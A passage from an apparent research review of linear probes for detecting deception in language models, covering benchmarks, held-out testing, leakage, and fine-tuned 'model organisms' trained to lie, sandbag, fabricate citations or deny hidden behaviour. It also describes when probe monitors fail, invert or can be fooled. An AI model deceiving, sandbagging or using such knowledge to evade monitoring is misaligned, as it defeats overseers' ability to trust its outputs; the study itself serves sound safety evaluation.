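The two sets of questions also differ. Nobody can answer the unanswerable ones, but the questions behind HP-KR's honest denials have answers that the model does not know. A direction that tracked only whether a question has an answer would detect nothing in HP-KR, so this one must track something broader, which could be the model's knowledge or just how obscure the question looks. Al Zami and colleagues accept that their results are consistent with the first explanation but do not establish it.

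A text baseline trained on the HP-KR questions alone would show how well topic and apparent difficulty predict the labels. Better still, researchers could teach a copy of the model some of the answers the original doesn't know, then compare the two models' denials on the same questions. This would keep the question and reply the same while changing what the model knows.

In a small experiment, Al Zami and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the knowledge direction from Llama's activations as it answered HP-KR questions. The share of replies that denied knowledge rose from 5% to 70%, although the model could still give the answers when asked for them. Random directions of the same size raised the share by at most 10 percentage points. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it reports what it knows. A correlation between the direction and the question's topic would not explain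 the effect. However, adding the direction had no usable effect, and the researchers call the experiment only suggestive.

### Having the unmodified model read the lies

Model organisms allow another control, because a fine-tuned liar in Liars' Bench consists of the original model plus a small set of added weights. Researchers can run the same transcript with or without those weights, and both versions are trained models that can interpret the text. If a detector works equally well on the original model's activations, the lies can be identified from the text, and the detector's success on that organism is no evidence that it detects the liar's internal state.

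On Llama's Gender Secret organism, whose lies and honest answers are all denials, the knowledge direction has an AUROC of 0.861 on the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.629 on the original model's. Al Zami and colleagues built the direction separately inside each model, but a direction built on the original model and applied to the fine-tuned one scores 0.865, about the same as the fine-tuned model's own direction. The difference therefore comes from the activations that the added weights produce.

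The result is still fragile. The direction scores less than 0.04 above the top of the random band, which is 0.824, and a version built without HP-KR's template scores 0.747, inside the band. On Mistral's Gender Secret organism, the knowledge direction scores 0.440. The lies and honest answers also differ in topic, and fine-tuning may have made the model more sensitive to the topic as well as training it to keep a secret.

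The Soft Trigger organisms provide an example of a test that fails this control. These models answer falsely when a trigger, such as a greeting, appears in the prompt. For the greeting trigger on Llama, the knowledge direction scores 0.943 on the liar, above a band that reaches 0.922, but it also scores 0.937 on the original model, above that model's band. The trigger is in the prompt, so the original model's activations separate the two groups even though that model never learned to lie in response to it. The liar might still have an internal signal of its own, but a test on this organism cannot reveal it.

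### Whether a text-based signal is still useful

Someone who only wants to catch lies may not care whether the signal comes from the text. A probe adds so little computation that it could still serve as a first filter even if it only picks up suspicious wording. On HP-KR, the direction from the ten new characters flags about 250 of the 2,139 replies, including about 122 of the 139 lies. A check that takes more computation could then be run on far fewer replies.

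But this argument only favours the probe if a text filter cannot catch the same lies. Here, a search for denials of knowledge flags 260 replies, 125 of which are lies, without access to the model. The case for a probe is stronger when the signs of lying in the text, such as tone or evasiveness, are hard to capture in a simple rule and a second model would cost too much to run on every reply.

Text-based signals can also fail when the wording changes. When Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the knowledge direction without HP-KR's template, the direction's average transfer AUROC fell from 0.823 to 0.791 on Llama and from 0.799 to 0.614 on Mistral. An operator who relies on such a signal would need to retest it whenever the prompts or the model's usual phrasing change.

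## What must be held out of training and selection?

A good score on held-out data shows only that a probe generalises across the ways those data differ from its training data. For instance, if a test set has new questions but the same two system prompts, a probe that merely detects the prompts will pass, then fail once someone rewords them. A dataset also stops being held out if researchers used it when choosing the layer or designing the method by hand, even if none of its rows entered the training set.

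The table lists eight things that researchers can hold out, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Held out | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Rows | The probe works on more replies to the same questions |
| Questions | It works on questions it has not seen |
| Templates and system prompts | It does not depend on one wording of the instructions |
| Styles | It works when the model writes differently |
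| Datasets | It works on data that someone built in another way |
| Kinds of deception | It works when the model lies about other things or for other reasons |
| Models | The method works on a model that played no part in its design |
| Data kept by a third party | The researchers' own choices did not adapt the method to the test |

Passing a test lower in the table doesn't guarantee passing those above it. For example, a dataset from another model may reuse the same questions and prompts.

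### How one question can leak

The simplest test splits the rows of one dataset at random, which can put related rows on both sides. The earlier Diana Ross example showed how this can mislead a text classifier, and it can mislead a probe in the same way. Suppose the training set contains the honest answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" and the test set contains the deceptive answer. To see what this can do to a score, let each activation be the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on whether the reply is deceptive:

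h = c·qᵢ + y·s·u,

where y is +1 for a deceptive reply and −1 for an honest one. The unit vector qᵢ belongs to question i, the unit vector u is the same for every question, and all of these vectors are at right angles. The training set has n questions, each in one version only. Fitting picks the shortest list of weights that gives every training row exactly its label. A deceptive answer to a new question then scores

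n s² / (n s² + c²),

which is positive, as it should be. The deceptive answer about Australia scores

(n s² − c²) / (n s² + c²),

because the probe has also learned to associate Australia with honesty. With n = 100, s = 1 and c = 20, the new question scores 0.2 and the Australia question −0.6. If every test question had its other version in the training set, the AUROC would be 0, although the same probe would rank replies to new questions perfectly.

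Leakage raises the score when replies to the same question share a label, as they may in data like HP-KR. When s is 0, the activations contain no information about deception, but the probe still labels a second reply to a training question correctly. The AUROC is therefore 1 on the leaked rows and 0.5 on new questions.

Keeping all replies to a question on the same side of the split prevents both errors. If *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* did not do this, the resulting leak would probably have lowered its scores, so it is unlikely to explain the study's AUROCs of 0.998 and above.

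The same care applies to selection. Natarajan and colleagues chose their best all-round probe using examples from AI Liar, Convincing Game and Instructed Deception. Its final average over ten datasets includes the remaining rows of these three, so it tests the choice on new rows from three datasets and on seven datasets not used in selection.

### New prompts

Cooney and colleagues built Varied Deception with different system prompts and questions for tuning and testing. They tuned settings such as the layer on 3,000 responses under ten honest and ten lie-inducing prompts. The test set has about 5,000 responses to trivia questions, under 64 prompts of each kind. Settings that happened to suit the wording of the 20 tuning prompts would have no advantage on the 128 test prompts. They generated both sets the same way, however, so the test supports claims about new prompts but not about new kinds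 of data.

Researchers with only a few wordings can hold out each one in turn, fitting the probe on the rest and testing it on the held-out wording. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, does this with its instructions. It points out that each round changes the wordings in both the training and the test data. A difference between rounds could therefore come from an unusual test wording or from a worse fit.

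### New styles

A model can also answer in a style that was absent from the probe's training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested this by adding a second instruction to the system prompt, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." The other seven styles were Shakespearean, childlike, formal, slangy, robotic, poetic and sarcastic, and each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies. The probe was trained only on replies without a style instruction. Its AUROC averaged over the eight styles was 0.652 on the 1B model, 0.759 on 4B, 0.609 on 12B and 0.485 on 27B. The study's explanation is that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe learned.

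A second experiment added replies in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four. At 27B, this probe averaged 0.983. The study presents this as a recovery from the collapse to chance in the first experiment, but in the second experiment, a probe trained without the styled replies had not collapsed. The table gives the averages over the four held-out styles.

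| | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Plain training, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Training with four other styles, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

For the 27B model, the probe read layer 27 in the first experiment and layer 34 in the second, which the study lists among its limitations. At layer 34, training on styles raised the average score by 0.062. The other 0.436 of the apparent recovery came with the change of layer, before the probe had trained on any styled replies. Style training was still useful, since it closed more than three quarters of the remaining gap to a perfect score. The score for sarcasm rose most, from 0.793 to 0.932.

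The study reports that it re-selected the layer during the augmented training, but not which data it used. If it used styled replies to choose the layer, the plain probe benefited from them too. If those replies included the four test styles, those styles were not held out from selection.

The change of layer doesn't explain everything, because the 4B results also differ between the two experiments, and the study mentions no change of layer there. Over all eight styles, the plain 4B probe averages 0.759 in the first experiment and 0.910 in the second. At both model sizes, the robotic and childlike styles are the two hardest in the first experiment and the two easiest in the second. On robotic replies, the 4B probe scores 0.542 in the first and 0.993 in the second. The cause could be an unreported change of layer or a difference in how the two experiments produced or processed the replies.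 Either way, little evidence remains that probes on larger models are more fragile, since the plain probes in the second experiment average 0.910 at 4B and 0.918 at 27B.

### New datasets

A new dataset usually changes the questions, the prompts and the reply format all at once. The same study has three datasets for each size of Gemma 3. The first contains factual questions that the model answers under an honest or deceptive instruction, the second contains role-play scenarios, and the third contains cases from MASK where the model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe. Every probe scored between 0.982 and 1.00 when the test rows came from its training dataset. The table shows how the probes scored on the other datasets.

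| Training data → test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → factual | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK → factual | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Average | 0.532 | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.418 |

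A probe's near-perfect score in its training domain thus predicts almost nothing about its score in other domains. The lowest value, 0.147, indicates a strong but inverted signal. The study concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. But the averages rise slightly from 1B to 12B and fall only at 27B, so the conclusion depends mostly on one model.

The study also tests whether these failures come from reading the wrong layer. For 12B and 27B, it refitted each probe at the layer that best suited the test dataset, and reports that the average fell by 0.048 and 0.028. However, the baselines it gives for this comparison, 0.711 for 12B and 0.602 for 27B, don't match the averages in the table, as they should. Including the same-dataset scores would give averages of 0.716 and 0.612, which are close but not identical to those baselines. Until someone resolves the discrepancy,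 the comparison is weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter.

The layer matters a great deal on Liars' Bench. Kretschmar and colleagues trained a probe on contrast pairs at layer 20 of Llama, and Al Zami and colleagues used the same recipe at layer 40. Al Zami and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each of six datasets, counting the contrast pairs as the sixth. For each dataset, the last column gives the average score of the five probes trained on the other datasets.

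| Test dataset | Contrast pairs, layer 20 | Contrast pairs, layer 40 | Single-dataset probes from elsewhere, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 1.00 | 0.972 | 0.787 |
| Instructed Deception | 0.95 | 0.971 | 0.827 |
| Insider Trading | 0.93 | 0.338 | 0.800 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.41 | 0.675 | 0.571 |
| HP-KR | 0.12 | 0.936 | 0.584 |

At layer 20, the contrast-pair probe seems to detect insider trading but fail completely on HP-KR, while at layer 40 the reverse seems true. Its score on HP-KR peaks at 0.967 in layer 36 and drops to 0.828 by layer 44. A researcher would need labelled examples from HP-KR to find the best layer for it, and the dataset would then no longer be a held-out test of that choice.

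The single-dataset probes averaged 0.983 on new rows from their own dataset and 0.732 on the other datasets. Six of their 30 scores on other datasets were below 0.5. A probe that Kretschmar and colleagues trained on the benchmark itself reached 0.97 on HP-KR even at layer 20, so the information needed to do better was evidently present in the activations.

### Predicting transfer from geometry

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that only some probes transfer because models have some directions for truth that work across many domains and others that work in only one. The Mahalanobis cosine, a measure of similarity between two probes' directions, predicts how well one probe will do on the other's data, explaining at least 95% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.95).

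The measure weights the ordinary cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

Since w₁ᵀΣw₂ is the covariance of the two probes' scores, the whole expression is the correlation between those scores. On Llama's single-dataset probes, Al Zami and colleagues found that this measure explained 82% of the variation in transfer, compared with 19% for the ordinary cosine. They also point out that if w₂ is a near-perfect probe for the test dataset, its scores almost copy the labels, so the measure is close to the correlation between the first probe's scores and the labels. Computing that correlation directly explained 93% of the variation. The measure therefore helps describe transfer between labelled datasets, but it can't predict how a probe will do on a kind of deception with no labelled data.

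### New kinds of deception

Different datasets can contain similar lies. All three datasets for Gemma 3, for example, use system prompts to induce deception. The study planned a fourth dataset on sandbagging, but at most one example per model passed its filters.

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models they had trained to lie. They fine-tuned 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type fabricates citations on AI safety, another underperforms at maths when asked in English, and all deny their hidden behaviour when asked about it. The contrast-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies from the original models and 0.52 on the organisms. A probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie in the last message?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The contrast-pair probe's AUROC fell less than its balanced accuracy, from 0.91 to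 0.75, so part of its problem was the threshold.

These tests differ in two ways, because the organisms lie about different matters and do so as a result of training. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave an unmodified model the instructions they had used to create the organisms that hide the user's gender. The contrast-pair probe was near chance on this prompted model too, so it fails on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the organisms.

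Such a test needs evidence that the organism believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the belief, then checked whether the belief carried over to new tasks. For instance, a model that secretly assumes the user is a woman should choose feminine word endings when it translates the user's sentence into French. The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 acted on their belief in 60% of such tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The researchers admit that this method is partly circular, because demonstrating a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Lies that leave no trace can't be reliably labeled for the test set, so a detector's score gives little evidence of how well it would catch them.

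### New models

A probe's weights are specific to one model's activations, so researchers cannot reuse them on another model. For example, Llama's activations have 8,192 numbers and Gemma 3 27B's have 5,376. To hold out a model, researchers therefore design a method on one model, fix its settings, and use it to build a new probe on another.

Al Zami and colleagues chose the layers and characters for their role-play directions on three further models before looking at any results. The extended direction transferred better than single-dataset probes on Gemma (0.921 against 0.746) and Mistral (0.810 against 0.716), as it had on Llama, but worse on Qwen (0.453 against 0.559).

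They suspected that Qwen was playing its roles poorly, since a judge rated only 28% of its replies as fully in character. A new prompt telling Qwen to stay in character raised this to 69%, but the direction still transferred at only 0.469. The reason for the failure is unknown. If they had tested only Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they might have concluded that the method works on large models in general.

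### Ways to improve transfer

The most obvious remedy is to train on several datasets. On Llama, probes trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth averaged 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one. The average rises to 0.915 without HP-KR. If HP-KR was dropped only as a test set and not from the training data, the probe trained on the other five datasets scored about 0.53 on it, so training on a broad mixture did little to help it detect lies unlike those in the mixture. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also warns that new kinds of deception may evade broadly trained detectors.

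Variety doesn't always help, either. When Cooney and colleagues used the more varied instruction pairs of Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. When Al Zami and colleagues raised the number of role-play questions from 30 to 150, the extended direction's average over five datasets fell from 0.899 to 0.881. Much of that drop came from questions on which the honest characters truthfully said they did not know.

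Another remedy is to give the probe fewer directions to choose from. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, applied their role-play method to Llama 3.2 3B and kept only the three directions along which the characters' average activations varied most. They then fitted probes to each reply's position along these directions. This improved most scores across five deception datasets, with some loss when the training and test rows came from the same dataset. That loss would be expected if the discarded directions encoded quirks of each dataset. Individual scores are uncertain because some test sets are small. AI Liar, for example, has 20 examples of each label, so its score has a standard deviation of 0.09 when the labels are shuffled.

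The benefit did not carry over directly to a larger model and a harder dataset. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the method on Llama-3.3-70B, where its probes scored 0.639 on transfer, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. Most of the gap came from HP-KR, a dataset that was not in the original tests. Without it, the two scored about the same, at 0.751 and 0.758. Adding the ten new characters raised the three-direction probes' score to 0.866, but the researchers had designed those characters in response to HP-KR.

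In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for useful directions in the training data themselves. They trained probes on role-play lies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset. They used PCA to reduce the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-play replies varied most. A search then repeatedly added the direction that most improved the score on the target dataset. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

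Yoo and Skapars derived the weights only from role-play data but used labelled target data to choose the directions. They tested each choice on target rows that the search had not used, so the gain is not just luck with particular rows. The target datasets themselves were not held out, so they rightly call the result an upper bound. It shows that a transferable probe exists within the role-play data, but not that anyone could find it without target labels.

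They also tried to find one without those labels. A language model read the replies at the two extremes of each direction, described the contrast between them, and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. Keeping the 19 directions with the highest rating in each of two runs gave 0.881 on insider trading, which closes 78% of the gap to the upper bound, and 0.662 on sandbagging, which closes 25%. These scores are better evidence of transfer than the upper bound, but they come from one model and one training dataset.

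Another option is to train the probe on the model's own writing. Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that probes transfer less well when they train on text the model did not generate, such as the statements in many contrast pairs. Consistent with this, when Al Zami and colleagues replaced their 550 contrast-pair examples with 3,285 of Llama's own answers, about half of them lies, the probe's average over the five datasets rose from 0.778 to 0.878. On Gemma, the same change raised it from 0.783 to 0.858.

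The comparison can't isolate the effect of the model's own writing, because the new training set was also six times as large and had labels for what the model believed. The score on HP-KR didn't improve, going from 0.936 to 0.935. On the identically worded HP-KR replies, it fell from 0.779 to 0.686.

### How a held-out set is used up

HP-KR began as a held-out test for role-play directions. When Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the published direction on Llama, it scored 0.148 on HP-KR at layer 20. The published deceptive characters lied by controlling what they disclosed rather than by denying knowledge, so the researchers added the ten new characters. They later built the knowledge direction on HP-KR's template.

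The researchers didn't use HP-KR labels to calculate the weights of these directions, but information from HP-KR still influenced the method because they had seen where the earlier one failed. They acknowledge this and describe HP-KR as development data. HP-KR accounted for about two thirds of the new characters' average gain over the published direction across the five datasets. On the other four datasets, the average gain was only 0.046, most of it from Harm-Pressure Choice.

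New HP-KR rows would protect against luck in the particular rows, but they would not make the dataset a held-out test again, because the researchers had responded to the subject of the whole dataset. A fresh test has to use lies that nobody had in mind when designing the method.

A benchmark can stop working as a held-out test in the same way across a research field. If each team reads the previous results and designs its method around the dataset with the lowest scores, that dataset gradually becomes part of everyone's development data, even though each team may truthfully report that it never trained on it.

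### Frozen tests and data from outside

Al Zami and colleagues had two sources of data that had not shaped their method. The first was the UK AI Security Institute's set of labelled Llama answers. Its test split has 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers, given under system prompts that the researchers had not used elsewhere. The institute also released answers from Gemma. The second source was the Aletheia's Quest competition.

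Their main detector puts the scores of the extended role-play direction and the knowledge direction on the same scale, then adds them. The table compares it with a contrast-pair probe at the same depth in each model.

| Test | Main detector | Contrast-pair probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, five Liars' Bench datasets | 0.906 | 0.778 |
| Gemma, three Liars' Bench datasets | 0.847 | 0.783 |
| Llama, institute's answers | 0.960 | 0.971 |
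| Gemma, institute's answers | 0.625 | 0.932 |
| Aletheia's Quest, eight test sets | 0.657 | 0.784 |

The main detector leads on the benchmark that guided its design but trails on all the outside data. This difference may come partly from the types of lies involved, not only from the design process. On Llama, nearly all of the detector's lead on the benchmark comes from Insider Trading, where the contrast-pair probe inverts, and the outside data may contain nothing comparable. Still, someone choosing a detector from the first two rows alone would have picked the wrong one for the other three.

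For the competition, the researchers wrote down the detector, the layer and the treatment of each reply before they read any test row. They also recorded a hash of the document, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The main detector averaged 0.657 across the eight test sets, which would have placed it 16th among the 30 published entries, with an uncertainty range from 13th to 20th. The top entry averaged 0.868 on the same sets. The main detector did especially badly on two of them, scoring 0.189 on Echoblast and 0.408 on a model that invents citations.

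The frozen plan named the main result in advance, which limited the choice of which result to present. Some of the plan's secondary versions of the test did much better. Keeping the models' written reasoning in the text raised the main detector to 0.758, or 7th place, and the role-play direction alone reached 0.799, or 3rd, under the same condition. Without the plan, the researchers could have reported third place and treated the reasoning as an obvious thing to include.

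The researchers departed from their plan twice and report both cases. The plan required a check on development data to confirm that each fine-tuned model had written the replies. Echoblast failed this check, but they kept it after looking at the text of its test replies. Without Echoblast, the average would have been 0.724, though the other entries' averages would have changed too. The second departure was in Blood on the Clocktower, where some transcripts were too long for the server. The plan was to shorten a transcript only after it had failed, but after the first failure they shortened every transcript over the limit to its last 4,096 tokens. This probably matters less, because the detector scored 0.604 there and the best competition entry that read activations scored only 0.610.

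Two of the competition's ten test sets are missing because the researchers could not access the fine-tuned models. The comparison with other entries is also somewhat uncertain, since it's unclear whether the official activations for the Qwen organisms came from the fine-tuned models or the original one.

A hash can prove that a frozen plan has not changed, but not that its authors avoided looking at the test data before they wrote it. Organisers can remove this doubt by keeping the labels private and scoring each submission once. Al Zami and colleagues scored their detectors after the competition's results were public, so readers have to rely on their account of what they had seen.

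## Can a probe pass these tests and still measure something other than deception?

Every null distribution and held-out test so far uses a set of activations and their labels, and the result doesn't depend on what the labels are called. If the replies labelled "lie" are exactly the replies labelled "told to lie", the AUROC, the label-shuffle p-value and the random band are the same for both labels. Testing which of the two the probe measures requires replies where the labels disagree, and adding more replies where they agree doesn't help.

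*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses "perfect aliasing" to mean that two candidate labels agree on all the fitting data. It studies this problem in a game where the labels can be made to disagree.

### The ally and the rival

In the game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for instance by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A good player tells an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Each trial has its own letter code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter always goes with the same answer.

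Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is the answer a good player would give. The two are equal on every ally trial and opposite on every rival trial. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true bit on ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest, and then applies it to rival trials. A probe for the prescribed answer, trained on the same ally trials, would have the same labels and therefore the same weights.

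The probe's AUROC for the true bit is the probability that a trial with bit 1 outscores a trial with bit 0. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is 0 whenever the bit is 1, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is the probability that a trial with bit 0 outscores a trial with bit 1. Ties count as half in both, so

AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any scores. The study checked it on 751 combinations of model and layer and found no deviations beyond rounding error. That result confirms that the code works but is not evidence about the models.

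The main experiment trained copies of Gemma-2-9B on the game with reinforcement learning, with a reward for telling allies the truth and a larger one for misleading rivals. The trained models gave rivals the wrong answer on every test trial. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, across three training runs. The prescribed answer on rival trials is the opposite bit, so the same probes had an average AUROC of 0.994 for that answer.

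Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the first number alone does not show that the models had learned to hide or discard the truth.

### Why the probe inverts

A toy model, which is not from the study, shows how a probe can end up following either label. Let t be +1 or −1 for the true bit and a be +1 or −1 for the prescribed answer, and let the activation be

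h = p·t·u + q·a·v,

where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The numbers p and q are the strengths with which the activation represents each quantity. On ally trials a = t, so h = t(pu + qv), and the shortest list of weights that fits the labels points along pu + qv. On rival trials a = −t, and the same weights give a score proportional to

t(p² − q²).

The probe is perfect on ally trials for any p and q. On rival trials, its AUROC for the true bit is 1 if p is larger and 0 if q is larger. Fitting the probe on both kinds of trial removes this ambiguity, because only a probe that ignores v can match the true bit on both.

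The results across layers fit this picture. Among the models whose full curves the study plots, every one whose ally-fitted probes inverted at the final layer also had earlier layers where ally-fitted probes scored 1.000 on rival trials. One plausible reason is that the coming answer becomes more prominent as the model gets closer to producing it.

Two other trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Their probes, fitted on ally trials, did not invert, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. The game still prescribed the opposite of the true bit in those rival trials, so the probes that did invert may follow the answer the model is about to give rather than the one the game prescribes. Ally trials cannot separate these two answers either, unless the model makes mistakes.

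The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 does not control for the amount of training data. The mixed probes had 700 training trials and the ally-fitted probes had about 350. However, a shortage of data would push a score towards 0.5, not towards 0. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of the model deceiving, which an operator may not have.

The most serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may read a copy of the prompt instead of anything resembling a belief. In another version, the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe on a prompted Gemma-2-9B then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, while a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no tested model reliably deceived rivals in this version, and three attempts to train a model to do so failed.

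The model also might not use the information a probe can detect. Adding the mixed probe's direction to a reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

### One frozen probe or a new one for each condition

Researchers often compare a model under different prompts, or before and after training, by fitting a new probe each time. A change in the score may then come from the model or from the new probe.

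In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 15 different system prompts. Ally probes fitted separately for each prompt had AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. One probe fitted under a reference prompt and applied unchanged to the other 14 had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the probe fitted to that prompt scored 0.080 and the reference-prompt probe scored 0.986 on the same trials, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

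The toy model can reproduce this disagreement. Suppose p = 2 and q = 1 under the reference prompt, so the frozen weights are 2u + v. Under a new prompt, p falls to 1 and q rises to 1.5. The frozen probe gives rival trials a score of t(2 − 1.5) = 0.5t, which ranks them correctly. A refitted probe has weights u + 1.5v and gives them t(1 − 2.25) = −1.25t, which ranks them in reverse. The activations have changed, but the true bit can be recovered as well as before.

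A frozen probe isn't always the better choice, because it tests only whether an old direction still works. Refitting tests whether the same recipe still finds a working direction. Mixed probes fitted on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 on the inferred bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The study recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results.

### What an inverted score means

An inverted score, meaning an AUROC far below 0.5, is evidence that the activations contain information about the truth. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.006, reversing its scores gives 0.994, which would be very unlikely if the activations were unrelated to the truth. So an inverted score cannot show that the model no longer represents the truth.

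A chance score doesn't show that the information has been lost. In the toy model, if p and q are equal, the ally-fitted probe gives every rival trial a score of 0 and has an AUROC of 0.5, yet a mixed probe would still recover the bit perfectly. The evidence would be stronger if new probes also failed after training on labelled deceptive examples. Even then, the information might be present in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

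An inversion would be expected if the probe had simply followed the model's answer, so it doesn't show that the model is hiding something from a monitor. Reversing the probe wouldn't produce a working detector, because it would then rank ally trials backwards, and an operator may not know which conversations are with an ally.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average score of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never rewarded the models for fooling a probe. It also cites the inverted score that Natarajan and colleagues found on part of MASK. Natarajan's group hypothesizes that the probe responds to departures from the role, which closely resembles the prescribed-answer reading. But the game does not show that perfect aliasing caused either result.

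### An instruction to lie and an actual lie

With contrast pairs, the obvious alternative is that the probe detects whether the model was told to lie rather than whether it did. If the model lies every time it is told to and at no other time, the two labels are identical, and no test on those pairs can distinguish them.

In the factual dataset of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the model answered correctly in 29 to 41% of the cases where it was told to lie. Suppose a probe detects only whether the prompt tells the model to lie, and does so perfectly. If the model never lies under an honest prompt, then on 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive prompts the probe would flag all 590 to 710 lies, but also the 290 to 410 correct answers given under deceptive prompts. Its AUROC as a lie detector would be between 0.85 and 0.89, so it could look like a good lie detector even though it detects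 only the instruction.

To check whether the probe detected lies or the deceptive prompt, the study separately scored the deceptive-prompt examples where the model lied and those where it answered correctly. The AUROC was 0.998 for lies and 0.999 for correct answers on the 4B model, and 1.000 and 0.998 on the 27B model. A probe that detected only lies should score near 0.5 on the correct answers, since neither they nor the honest replies they are compared with are lies. The study concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, whether or not the model then lies.

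It also concludes that such probes cannot distinguish successful from failed deception, but these numbers don't establish that. Suppose honest replies score below 1, correct answers under a deceptive prompt score between 2 and 3, and lies score between 4 and 5. Both AUROCs would then be 1, even though the probe separates lies from correct answers perfectly. To support its conclusion, the paper would need to compare lies with correct answers under the same deceptive instruction.

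The ally and rival study made a similar comparison with probes trained to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one. Among rival trials under a deceptive instruction, the AUROCs for whether the model actually answered falsely were 0.607 and 0.080 with two wordings of the instructions. The other three wordings were left out because they did not produce enough answers of both kinds. In another control, the researcher inserted replies that stated no value, and probes could still use the activations on those replies to tell the two instructions apart.

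### Is an intention to deceive worth detecting?

A detector of intentions is arguably useful even if it can't tell successful lies from failed ones. A bank, for example, would want to know about attempted fraud as well as successful fraud. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* suggests using its probes to flag a model that operates under deceptive instructions, even when its output happens to be correct. This argument also fits what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope, under which a detector only has to contribute to a wider audit.

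But a model told to lie may not intend to. If it answers correctly, it may have tried to lie and failed, or it may have ignored the instruction. In the second case it had no intention to deceive, so a probe that detects intentions should not flag its answer. The probe scored correct answers given after an instruction to lie almost exactly like lies. This supports the intention reading only if most of those answers were failed attempts to lie, and we can't tell that from the scores.

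An instruction to deceive is in the prompt, so a text filter could find it too. The case that a probe detects intention depends on finding the same signal when nobody has told the model to deceive.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) looked for such a signal in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In both the instructed and spontaneous settings, the system prompt describes a scenario and states a fact, and the user asks about it. The instructed prompts tell the model to be honest or to deceive, while the spontaneous prompts only give it an incentive to deceive. GPT-4.1 Mini then classified the spontaneous replies as deceptive or not.

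| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

A probe that detected only the instruction would have nothing to detect in the spontaneous prompts, so the score of 0.918 is evidence that instructed probes can detect more than the instruction. However, that is the score at the best of several token positions. Probes trained on instructed replies also failed to identify the type of spontaneous deception, correctly classifying only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

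Luikham also compared the average directions from honest to deceptive replies in the two settings. Their cosine was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against a chance value of 0.011, the typical size of a cosine between random directions in 8,192 dimensions. But differences between averages tend to point along the directions in which activations vary most, so even unrelated differences could have a cosine well above 0.011. The cosine between two unrelated contrasts in the same scenarios would be a better comparison.

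It is still unclear whether the shared component represents an intention to deceive. The judge labelled the spontaneous replies from their text, so a probe could reproduce those labels by comparing the reply with the fact in the prompt. A probe applied to the last token of the prompt, before the spontaneous reply began, scored only 0.604, which is consistent with this explanation. An intention formed before the reply should have been detectable at that token, but the model may decide to deceive only as it writes.

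### Deception datasets that look like tests

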